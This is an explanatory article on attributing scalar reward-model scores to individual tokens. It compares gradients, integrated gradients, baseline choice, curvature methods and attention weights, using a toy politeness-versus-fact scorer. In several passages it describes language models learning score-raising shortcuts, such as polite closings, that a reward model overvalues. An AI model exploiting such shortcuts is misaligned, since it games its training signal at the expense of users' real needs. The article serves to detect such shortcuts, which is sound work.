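# Token-level attribution of reward model scores: gradients, attention and leave-one-out

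## What does it mean to say which words drive a reward model's score?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score, which estimates how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use these scores to train language models and to pick the best of several candidate answers. Token-level attribution methods divide a score among the words of the response to find the passages on which it depends. The score alone does not show whether a long reply did well because of its accuracy, its length or a polite last line.

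Knowing which words drive a reward model's score matters because training pushes a language model towards whatever raises that score. If a polite last line raises it more than a correct answer does, the language model will learn to write polite last lines. A feature that raises the score without the quality the score should measure is a shortcut, and a dependable attribution would help developers find shortcuts before they train a language model with the reward model. But "the words that drive the score" is ambiguous, and much of the ambiguity comes from how people build and train reward models, before anyone picks an attribution method.

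### From text to a number

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention computes a set of weights for every position in the text, covering that position and the earlier ones, and uses the weights to mix in information from those positions. After the last layer, each position has a hidden state, another list of numbers that depends on the token there and on everything before it. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) analyzes Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

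An ordinary language model converts the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that output layer with a scalar head, a single linear layer with one output:

r(x, y) = w·h + b

Here x is the prompt, y the response, h the hidden state at the last token, w a list of learned weights of the same length as h, and b a constant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the default design, and it is still in use. For example, *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural propriety, adds this head to two small Qwen3 models and then trains the whole network.

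The score w·h is a sum over the entries of h, not over words. Because the score is linear in h, Nadaf can split it exactly among the network's layers, which shows how much each layer added at the last position. Earlier words affect the score only through what attention carries forward to the last token, and that process is far from linear. The network doesn't supply usable word-by-word scores either. The scalar head could be applied at any position, but the standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, discards the outputs at every token except the last, both in training and in use.

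The gradient of the score with respect to an embedding is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding. Each slope is the rate at which the score would change if that number rose a little. Training uses gradients with respect to the network's weights, while gradient-based attribution methods compute them with respect to the input.

### Training on comparisons

The training data are comparisons between responses to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 33,000 prompts for the reward model of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. Hired labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking.

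To learn from pairs, developers need a rule that connects two scores to a preference. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training then minimises the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the labeler preferred and y_l is the other. The loss is large when the preferred response scores lower, and it shrinks towards zero as that response's score rises above the other's. Under this rule, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first response. A difference of 0 means an even chance, and a difference of 2 means a chance of about 88 percent.

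Reward models match human judgement only loosely. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group about 70 percent of the time. An attribution therefore explains how the model imitates the labelers, whose actual reasons may have been quite different.

The main use of the finished model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective has the form

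maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

in which π is the language model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before the training, and KL measures how far the two have drifted apart. The factor β sets the price of drifting. A simpler use, best-of-N sampling, skips the training: the language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Some related models are designed to give more detailed output than a single score. Outcome reward models, common in mathematics, estimate at every token whether the solution will end up correct. Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning, and generative judges write a verdict in words. Attribution is most useful for plain scalar reward models, which give one score for a response of any length. From here on, "reward model" means this kind.

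### The zero of the score is arbitrary

The Bradley–Terry loss contains nothing but a difference. Suppose someone adds an amount c(x), which may depend on the prompt but not on the response, to every score. Then

(r(x, y₁) + c(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + c(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

so every preference probability stays the same, and so does the loss. The comparisons cannot determine c(x). They cannot determine the constant b in the scalar head either, since it cancels in the same way. The InstructGPT team simply chose a value for it, such that responses written by labelers scored 0 on average.

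RLHF does not determine whether a score of 3, on its own, is high or low. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions lead to the same preferences and the same best policy under the objective above.

The offset in a real trained model can hold information about the prompt, so it would be a mistake to divide the offset among the words of one response. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took six open reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. This didn't change any ranking within a prompt. But when they pooled the responses to all prompts and kept the top-scoring 30 percent, the kept set was less helpful than the one selected by raw scores for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on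 a scale from 0 to 4. The raw scores had been higher for prompts whose candidate answers were better overall.

A small invented scorer shows what this does to attributions. Let a response have up to three parts: a courteous opening a, a courteous closing b and a correct fact c, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score is

r = 2·min(1, a + b) + 0.5c.

| Parts present | Score |
|---|---|
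| none | 0 |
| fact only | 0.5 |
| opening only, closing only, or both | 2 |
| fact with opening, with closing, or with both | 2.5 |

The two courtesies are redundant because either one adds 2 points and having both adds no more. The scorer also has an obvious shortcut, since politeness adds four times as much to the score as being right.

Percentage shares of a raw score depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point. The full response scores 2.5, and one might say that courtesy accounts for 80 percent of that. Adding 10 to every score leaves the scorer's preferences unchanged, but the full response then scores 12.5 and courtesy accounts for 16 percent. Subtracting 3 from the original scores instead makes the total negative, so the percentage no longer makes sense.

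### Against what?

The remedy is to explain a difference between two scores. One option is to compare the response with a baseline, a neutral input with no content, and divide r(x, y) − r(x, baseline) among the tokens. In the toy scorer, the natural baseline is the empty response. Keeping the prompt in place makes b and c(x) cancel, so the score's zero point no longer matters. If the baseline also blanks out the prompt, the offset comes back, and the attribution method has to assign it to something.

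No baseline is neutral. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise the user to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Reward models are trained on pairs of real responses, which are unlikely to include an empty reply or a row of padding tokens. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the general point that learned scores support meaningful comparisons only between items that similar training comparisons connect. The score of an artificial baseline is therefore mostly extrapolation, which affects every attribution measured from it.

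The other option is to explain a margin, the score of one response minus the score of another response to the same prompt. The margin is the quantity that training constrains, and explaining it can give a very different answer from explaining a single response's score. For example, response P has a courteous opening and a fact and scores 2.5, while response Q has a courteous opening and a closing and scores 2. Measured against the empty response, 2 of P's 2.5 points come from its opening. But P's margin over Q is 0.5, and all of it comes from the fact, because Q has a courteous opening too.

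Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, chose to explain comparisons because the meaning of a score on its own is unclear, and most explanation methods need an interpretable output. The margin between two responses seems the better default whenever a second response exists. When there is only one, attribution has to use a baseline, and the baseline should be reported with the result.

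The scale of an attribution depends on the reward model. In theory the unit is log-odds, but in practice some models spread their scores far more widely than others, so a token with an attribution of 0.5 in one model may matter more than a token with 2 in another. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) divides margins by the standard deviation of each model's scores before comparing models.

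### Sensitivity, contribution and change

Three families of methods do the dividing:

- Gradient methods compute the slope of the score with respect to each token's embedding, at the actual input or along a path that leads to it from a baseline.
- Attention methods take the weights that the network itself computed when it mixed information between positions, and treat a large weight on a token as a sign of importance.
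- Removal methods delete or replace a token or a span (a run of neighbouring tokens, such as a sentence), score the response again and record the difference.

Attribution methods have a short history with reward models. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) drew saliency maps, which are heat maps of the inputs that matter most, for reward functions in gridworlds and Atari games. They knew of no earlier use of neural-network interpretability on reward functions. Four years later, Jiang and colleagues knew of no feature-importance or contrastive explanations for language reward models, and they developed contrastive ones. Most of the growth since then has come from work on token-level rewards, which give each token its own share of the reward during training. *TGDPO* (2025), for example, builds such rewards into a preference-training method. This work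 aims to produce better language models, and explanation is at most a by-product.

People use all three families of methods to find which words matter, but that can mean three different things. It can mean how fast the score would move if a token's representation shifted slightly (sensitivity), how much of the score's difference from the baseline belongs to each token (contribution), or what the score would be if someone edited the text in a particular way.

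Sensitivity and contribution can rank inputs differently even in a simple weighted sum. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of two investments whose total value in ten years is 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The total is more sensitive to the second investment, where each extra dollar adds $10 rather than $1.05. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second $10,000. The contributions rank the investments in the opposite order from the sensitivities, and both rankings are correct. The investor would use the sensitivities to decide where to put the next dollar and the contributions to account for the total from the current investments.

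In a weighted sum, contribution and change agree, because removing the first investment lowers the total by exactly its contribution. They no longer agree when there is redundancy. For the full toy response, with a = b = c = 1, the answers are as follows.

| | Opening | Closing | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (slope at the full response) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Contribution (against the empty response) | 2, shared with the closing | 2, shared with the opening | 0.5 |
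| Change if that part alone goes | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The slopes for the courtesies are zero because a + b is already 2, well past the point where min(1, a + b) stops rising. Deleting one courtesy changes nothing because the other is enough to get the full 2 points. Yet deleting both would lower the score by 2, which is most of the difference between 2.5 and 0. Shrikumar and colleagues built a small network with the same behaviour to show that slopes and single removals can both miss inputs that matter. Someone who looked only at the first or last row of the table would conclude that facts affect this score and courtesies do not.

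A better method cannot remove the conflict altogether. Suppose we want to give each part one number, so that the numbers for any group of parts add up to the drop in score from deleting that group. Deleting the opening alone lowers the score by 0, so its number must be 0, and the same goes for the closing. But deleting both lowers the score by 2, which does not match the sum of their numbers. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this for the methods they study, showing that the attributions match the effect of every possible removal only if the model behaves linearly. One number per token is not enough to record how tokens interact. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves a related limit, that no saliency map can satisfy both completeness and a weak form of the local notion of importance. Plain gradients meet the weak local requirement. Completeness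 requires the attributions to sum to the score minus the baseline's score.

### Faithful to what?

Different methods give different numbers, so we need a standard for deciding which is right. The usual standard is faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The two are easy to confuse when explaining reward models, because readers have their own views about what makes a response good. An attribution that gave the correct fact in the toy response a high score and the courtesies low ones would seem plausible to almost anyone. But it would hide the shortcut, and a developer who believed it would go on to train a language model with a reward model that mostly rewards courtesy.

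We can't directly observe how a network with eight billion parameters reasons, so any test of faithfulness needs a proxy. The most useful proxy is intervention, which means changing the input or part of the network and checking whether the score changes as the attribution predicts. This makes faithfulness measurable, but the result depends on the intervention. Suppose a method splits the 2 points for courtesy evenly between the opening and the closing. Deleting both lowers the score by 2, as the attribution predicts. Deleting only the closing should lower it by 1, but the score doesn't change. Nadaf gives the same warning about the internal components of reward models, where a component's contribution to the score can differ from the effect of disabling it. A claim that an attribution is faithful is therefore incomplete without the intervention used to test it.

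## How do gradient methods divide a score among tokens?

Gradient methods need access to the network's internals, which open reward models allow, but they don't need rewritten versions of the response. The method that needs the least computation calculates the gradient of the score once, at the response itself. Integrated gradients calculates gradients at many points between a baseline and the response, and its attributions add up to the difference between the response's score and the baseline's.

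### Slopes at the response

E is the full list of token embeddings, including those of the prompt, and e_i is the embedding of token i. The raw gradient for token i, written ∇_i r(E), has one slope for each entry of e_i, which is 4,096 slopes per token in the Skywork model that Nadaf analyzes. A forward pass runs the text through the network to compute the score. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from the score back to the embeddings, which gives the slopes for every token at once.

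The score's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the gradients for the response's tokens. The constant b in the scalar head has zero gradient for every token, and an offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt has zero gradient for the response's tokens.

A heat map shows one number per token, so the token's 4,096 slopes must be combined. A common choice is the length of the list of slopes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this length is the largest change in the output, per unit of distance, that a tiny shift of the token's embedding could cause. The paper studies text-generating models, where the output is the logit of a candidate next word (its raw score before the network turns scores into probabilities). Logits and reward scores are both weighted sums of the final hidden state, so the same arithmetic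 applies to a reward model.

The length of a token's gradient doesn't explain a reward well. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the token raises or lowers the score. Also, the change to the token's embedding that would move the score most may not point towards any real word.

### Slope times distance

We get a sign, and a clearer meaning, by picking a particular change. Suppose we replace token i with a neutral token whose embedding is e_0 and leave everything else alone. If the score behaves like a straight line between the two embeddings, then

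r(E with token i replaced) ≈ r(E) + ∇_i r(E)·(e_0 − e_i),

and rearranging gives the token's attribution:

r(E) − r(E with token i replaced) ≈ ∇_i r(E)·(e_i − e_0).

The dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", so each token gets one signed number. This is gradient times input difference, usually called gradient times input when e_0 is the zero vector.

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies this estimate to process reward models because it takes less computation than replacing tokens one at a time. For an N-token text, replacement takes N forward passes on top of the original one, while the estimate takes one forward and one backward pass for all the tokens. In an example that Liu and colleagues timed on one graphics card, a forward pass took 0.069 seconds and a backward pass 0.027. At those speeds, the estimate takes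 about 0.1 seconds and 500 separate replacements take about 35 seconds.

How good is the estimate? Taylor's theorem gives the size of its error as

½ |Δᵀ H Δ|, with Δ = e_i − e_0,

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, at some point between the two embeddings. The Hessian records how fast the slopes themselves change. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, prove a matching formula for several tokens changing together. For a given curvature, the error grows with the square of the distance, and replacing a word is not a small step. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, put the condition plainly: gradients are a good proxy only if the model is roughly linear over the change the reader cares about, and ordinary training does nothing to make it so.

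Gradient estimates both succeed and fail on the toy scorer, r = 2·min(1, a + b) + 0.5c. Removing any one part from the full response changes its value by 1, so the estimates equal the slopes: 0 for a, 0 for b and 0.5 for c. They exactly match the effects of deleting each part on its own.

If a response has no closing and an opening so effusive that a = 2, the courtesy term is still 2·min(1, 2) = 2 and its slope is still zero. The method therefore estimates that deleting the opening would leave the score unchanged, when it would lower the score by 2 points. So the method can fail even for the single replacement it is meant to approximate.

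Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a function of the same shape to argue against plain gradients. Their minimum requirement, sensitivity, is that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output also differs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Gradients break this rule where the function has gone flat, because the gradient there is zero.

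### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in the same paper, gets around the flat region by starting from the baseline. Let E′ be the list of baseline embeddings. The method draws a straight line from E′ to E, and a number α running from 0 to 1 marks the position along it. For entry j of token i's embedding, the attribution is

IG_ij = (e_ij − e′_ij) × ∫₀¹ ∂r(E′ + α(E − E′))/∂e_ij dα.

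In words, it is the distance the entry travels times its average slope along the way. Adding over the entries gives the token's attribution:

A_i = Σ_j IG_ij.

If a token's entries contribute +3 and −3, their sum is 0, which is right if the two effects cancel in the score. Liu and colleagues instead take the Euclidean length of the list of contributions, which would give about 4.2. Lengths can still rank tokens by influence, but they lose the sign, and their total has no particular meaning.

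For the toy scorer, with the empty response as the baseline, all three parts of the response grow together from 0 to 1. At position α, the courtesies sum to 2α. Each courtesy has a slope of 2 until α reaches one half, where the term saturates, and a slope of 0 after that. The average slope is 1, so the opening and closing each get 1. The fact has a constant slope of 0.5 and gets 0.5. The total is 2.5, the full difference in score between the response and the empty one. The attributions now show the shortcut that the plain gradient missed.

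A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly for a real network, so in practice it averages the slopes at m evenly spaced points:

A_i ≈ (e_i − e′_i)·(1/m) Σₖ ∇_i r(E′ + (k/m)(E − E′)), for k = 1, …, m.

When m = 1, the only point is the response itself, so the formula reduces to gradient times input difference. The table lists the compute required alongside the toy results. For comparison, the last row shows the exact effect of replacing each of N tokens separately.

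| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Opening, closing, fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Gradient times input difference | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, m steps | m, plus 1 for the baseline's score | m | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Separate replacements | N + 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0.5 |

### Completeness, and what it can check

The total of 2.5 was no accident. Completeness holds for any score that is continuous and has slopes almost everywhere, and the proof takes two lines. Let g(α) = r(E′ + α(E − E′)) be the score at position α on the path. Then

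g′(α) = Σ_i (e_i − e′_i)·∇_i r(E′ + α(E − E′)), by the chain rule, and so

Σ_i A_i = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = g(1) − g(0) = r(E) − r(E′).

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes completeness as giving meaning to the size and sign of attributions. An attribution of 0.5 means half a point of the difference between the input's score and the baseline's, whereas a gradient's length is not measured in score points.

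Completeness also gives a test of whether m is large enough, because the approximate attributions should add up to nearly r(E) − r(E′). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 percent of this difference, and they advise raising m if it does not. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation network. For the toy scorer, 5 steps give attributions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, which sum to 2.1 instead of 2.5. With 25 steps the attributions are 0.96, 0.96 and 0.5, which sum to 2.42, about 3 percent short.

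With reward models, a response may score almost the same as its baseline, making 5 percent of the difference so small that even a good approximation will fail the check. It makes more sense to report the approximation error in score units, next to the typical margin between responses.

The test checks only the arithmetic, so a split that gave all 2.5 points to the closing would also pass. Integrated gradients along a different path would pass too. If the path raises the opening from 0 to 1 first, then the closing, then the fact, the opening gets 2 points and the closing gets 0, because the courtesy term has already saturated before the closing changes.

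Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values. That is why the two courtesies got 1 each. Integrated gradients also gives the same attributions for any two networks with identical outputs on every input, which is not always true of the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, although it uses a baseline too.

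These theorems support the method, but they don't make its answer unique. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that every such proof fixes the class of methods in advance, and with it the path. If we allow averages over several paths, the Shapley value (a token's average contribution over all orders in which tokens could be added) satisfies the same axioms and can give a different answer. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and an input of x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients gives the whole output to x₁, since x₁ is the smaller of the two at every point on the line, while the Shapley value gives each input one half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

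### Choosing a baseline for a reward model

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores close to zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. A score near zero makes sense for a classifier, whose output lies between 0 and 1, but it means nothing for a reward model, whose zero is arbitrary. Essay scorers are an easier case. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020) could use an all-zero baseline on the grounds that an empty essay should score 0. For reward models, only the absence of signal is left as a criterion, and several baselines could meet it.

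The zero vector is the usual baseline for text. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that it corresponds to no valid input, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding can stand for a word with no importance. They made this argument about the text models of 2017, and it is less obvious for current ones. An alternative baseline, the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, is closer to the embeddings of real tokens but doesn't correspond to any token either.

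A padding token, which developers add to make texts equal in length, at least has a real embedding. Wu and colleagues chose it because it almost never appears inside a response, and it also gave the best training results of the four neutral tokens they compared. Madsen and colleagues object that ordinary language models never learned to treat padding as an absence of information. Both points can be true. In the Qwen models, the padding token also marks the boundary between documents, so the network has learned it well, but as a sign that one text has ended and another begins.

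When the baseline is another response, the attributions sum to the margin. For the earlier pair, P (opening and fact) and Q (opening and closing), the courtesies sum to at least 1 everywhere on the line from Q to P, so their slopes stay at zero and the fact gets the entire margin of 0.5. Real text is harder to handle because integrated gradients must match each token of P with a token of Q, and two independently written answers rarely have the same length, let alone matching positions. The method suits pairs in which one response is a light edit of the other.

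A developer can also average over many baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the attributions then sum to the score minus the baselines' mean score. If the baselines are other responses to the same prompt, this difference is the same kind of adjusted score that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used to remove the prompt's offset. Averaging doesn't solve the alignment problem, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of baselines.

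The choice changes the question, not just the precision of the answer. Here is the full toy response measured from three different starting points.

| Baseline | Opening | Closing | Fact | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty response | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Opening only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Closing and fact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows are correct, and the last one explains why the full response scores no higher than the same response without its opening. But someone who saw only that row, and wasn't told its baseline, might conclude that nothing in the response affects the score.

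Whatever baseline is used for the response, the prompt should stay unchanged. Its tokens are then the same in the baseline and the input, so their attributions are exactly zero, and the offset c(x) cancels. It would not cancel if the baseline blanked the prompt too. To find which words of the prompt matter, one can instead attribute the margin between two responses, since c(x) drops out of it. The formatting tokens should also stay fixed, especially the last one, because the scalar head computes the score from the hidden state there. Sundararajan and colleagues did something similar in their translation example, zeroing every token except the start and end markers.

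Replacing tokens one for one gives a baseline as long as the response. If a reward model favours long answers, some of that preference may already be present in the score of, say, 400 padding tokens, and that part won't be attributed to any word of the real response. Two responses of different lengths also have different baselines, so subtracting one response's total attribution from the other's gives the margin between their scores minus the difference between their baseline scores. Publishing the baseline score r(E′) along with the attributions makes both effects visible.

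### The points in between are not text

The main objection to integrated gradients is that its attributions average slopes measured mostly at artificial inputs. Halfway along the path, for example, every token of the response is a blend of its own embedding and the baseline's. No text produces such an input, so the model was never trained on one, either in its original language training or in the preference comparisons. The toy scorer's formula guarantees that it behaves well between 0 and 1, but a network with billions of parameters has no such guarantee.

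Liu and colleagues examined the integration path in a small Llama 3.2 model. In one example, the model predicts that a person is "liberal", and the plain gradient points to the word "Columbia" earlier in the sentence. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline put disproportionate weight on the earliest tokens and obscure "Columbia".

Liu and colleagues then plotted the slopes at separate values of α to find the cause. Near the baseline, at α around 0.01, the slopes were large and fell off roughly exponentially with position in the text. In the middle of the path, they often peaked at function words such as "and". They resembled the plain gradient only near α = 1. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern near the baseline to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. The slopes near the baseline dominate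 the average because they are the largest. Computing the average also took about 20 times as much computation as the plain gradient.

Normalization probably contributes to the large slopes as well. Llama models rescale the vector at each position to a standard size before attention acts on it. A blend very close to zero therefore enters the first attention layer at almost full size, and a small absolute change in it has a large effect.

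Liu and colleagues also ran a larger test with six generative models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. One asks for the last word of a story passage and the other for the last word of a translation from German. They replaced the top-ranked 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. A larger fall means a better ranking. Integrated gradients did clearly worse than gradient times input in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, came within 0.01 of it in five, and did clearly better in one, the translation task with Gemma 3 4B. One might have expected the test to favour integrated gradients, because that method uses the same zero vectors as its baseline.

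Replacing tokens with padding instead nearly eliminated the differences on the two Gemma models, including the one win, but integrated gradients stayed clearly behind on the Llama models. The finding therefore depends partly on the model and partly on how tokens are removed.

These experiments attributed next-word predictions, not reward scores. Developers usually build reward models from the same kind of pretrained network, so attention sinks should be present in them too, and an attribution that assigns most of a reward score to the first few words of a response deserves suspicion. The test may also have exaggerated the problem in two ways. Liu and colleagues used 20 steps, the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest, on a path where the slopes change fastest near the start. They also ranked tokens by the length of their attribution vectors, so large positive and negative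 entries that would cancel in a signed sum counted in full. A developer can check for the effect by plotting the slopes against α for a few responses.

### Training the model to understand absence

Madsen and colleagues reply that the baseline is at fault and that training can fix it. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a masked diffusion model, which learns to predict tokens that have been randomly replaced with a special mask token. Because the model sees the mask constantly during training, the mask's embedding becomes a learned representation of "no information at this position." They compute integrated gradients from the mask embedding to the real token and say the path consists of states the model was trained on.

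This description seems too generous, because in training each token is either fully present or fully masked. A blend of 30 percent mask and 70 percent word is as artificial as any other blend. Mask training covers both ends of the path, which removes the worst feature of the zero baseline, but it does not cover the points in between. The argument better supports removal methods, which replace the whole token and so do not use those points.

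Steerling-8B is also a generative model, and a standard scalar reward model has not been trained to interpret a mask token. But Madsen and colleagues say that their approach also works in fine-tuning, though with weaker guarantees, so developers could mask random response tokens while training a reward model on comparisons. How this would affect the accuracy of the scores is an open question.

### Using curvature

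Pramanik and colleagues start from a different complaint, that slopes alone miss too much. Their method, HETA, scores each earlier token's influence on the next predicted word as

A_i = M_i (β S_i + γ D_i).

M_i is token i's share of the attention flowing to the predicted position. S_i is the sum of the absolute values of the second derivatives that involve token i. D_i is how much masking token i changes the predicted probabilities, measured by the same KL divergence that RLHF uses to measure drift. The weights β and γ were both 0.5 in the main experiments.

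The function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the point (0, 0), with a baseline of (−1, −1), shows why gradients fall short. The function is zero along the whole path from the baseline to the point, so the plain gradient and integrated gradients both give zero to both inputs. Yet raising x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1.

The example is correct, but it is weak evidence for using curvature. The output is zero at both ends of the path, so there is no difference to divide, and zero is the right contribution. The function is also made of straight pieces, so its second derivatives at that point are zero too. In the toy scorer, every second derivative at the full response is also zero, so S_i would miss the courtesies just as the slopes do. Pramanik and colleagues also discuss smooth functions that are nearly flat, but deep in the flat region of the one they use, the curvature is about as small as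 the slope. Curvature can reveal a bend in the score near the response but not one further away.

In tests on generative models by Pramanik and colleagues, HETA beat integrated gradients by a wide margin. One test used 2,000 paragraphs that each joined an irrelevant story segment to a scientific fact, followed by a question about the fact. The measure was the attribution on the relevant evidence minus the attribution on the story. On the model GPT-J, HETA got 4.80 and integrated gradients got −0.34. Those figures are hard to interpret, because the difference can't exceed 1 if token attributions are never negative and add up to 1, as the paper specifies. Two other language models labeled the words that counted as evidence, so the test rewards plausible attributions at least as much as faithful ones.

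HETA also did far better on measures of how perturbing the input according to the attributions shifts the output (10.3 against 1.87 for GPT-J on one dataset). But HETA already contains a masking term, which gives it an advantage on any such test.

To work on a reward model, HETA would have to replace D_i with the drop in score, because a reward model has no next-word distribution to compare. HETA's scores are never negative, so they could not distinguish words that raise a reward from words that lower it, and they sum to a meaningful total only when the tokens interact weakly. HETA also loses the main advantage of gradients, which is that they take little computation. Pramanik and colleagues report higher running time and memory use, especially on long texts, and for a 70-billion-parameter model they computed the second-order terms in only the last six layers. The masking term alone needs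 a forward pass for every token, and with that much computation a developer can replace each token and measure the change in score directly.

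## What do a reward model's attention weights show?

A reward model computes attention weights every time it scores a response, so an attribution based on them requires no gradients or additional scoring runs. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. At any position, a head's weights are positive and add up to 1, so a token's weight can be mistaken for its share of the score.

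### The last token's row

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a method called Attention Based Credit. The method is designed to produce token-level rewards for RLHF, but the weights it uses amount to an attribution. It takes the attention weights for the last token's position, because the scalar head uses only that token's hidden state. It uses the last layer, which Chan and colleagues consider the most relevant to the prediction, and averages the weights over the heads. It then rescales the weights on the response tokens so that they add up to 1, and gives each token a reward equal to its weight times the score.

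Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the response is "Paris, idiot", which has three tokens and a reward score of 3. The reward model's last layer has two attention heads.

| | Prompt | "Paris" | Comma | "idiot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Head 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Rescaled over the response | – | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
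| Share of the score | – | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The insult gets half the credit. Chan and colleagues report that training with such rewards is faster and more stable, but that doesn't show whether the shares are right.

### Weights have no sign

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the whole score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If "Paris" alone would have scored 4, the insult lowers the response's score by one point, but the method gives the insult a share of 1.5.

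Chan and colleagues expect limited harm, because a response with good and bad parts should score near 0 and leave little to divide. But this assumes that 0 marks a neutral response, when a reward model's zero is arbitrary. If 6 were subtracted from every score, this response would score −3, with a share of −1 for "Paris" and −1.5 for the insult. Chan and colleagues suggest the method of Shrikumar and colleagues as an alternative that allows both positive and negative shares but takes more computation.

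Attention weights don't explain the margin between two responses' scores either. A reward model processes the two responses separately, so no attention weight connects a token in one to a token in the other. Each response's rescaled weights add up to 1 whether it scores higher or lower than the other.

The sign of an attribution may matter less for training than for explanation. Wu and colleagues compute a signed gradient estimate with process reward models, but they keep only its size because training went worse with the sign included.

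### A large weight can carry little information

The weight is only one of two factors in what attention collects from a position. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output as

Σ_i α_i f(h_i),

where α_i is the weight on position i, h_i is the hidden state there, and f is a linear transformation that the network has learned. A position with weight 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08. A position with weight 0.1 and a vector of length 4 adds one of length 0.4, five times as long.

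Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a language model that turns text into representations. Separator tokens, commas and periods got large attention weights but contributed little, because their vectors were short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. These results support the interpretation that a head puts its weight on a separator when it has no useful information to gather.

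Reward models usually start from text-generating models, where attention sinks at the first token follow a similar pattern. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vector, which is used to compute f, is much smaller than other tokens'. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) produced sinks at arbitrary positions by changing which tokens could attend to which, or by amplifying the variance of chosen tokens' representations. A sink therefore doesn't have to reflect the meaning of the word at that position.

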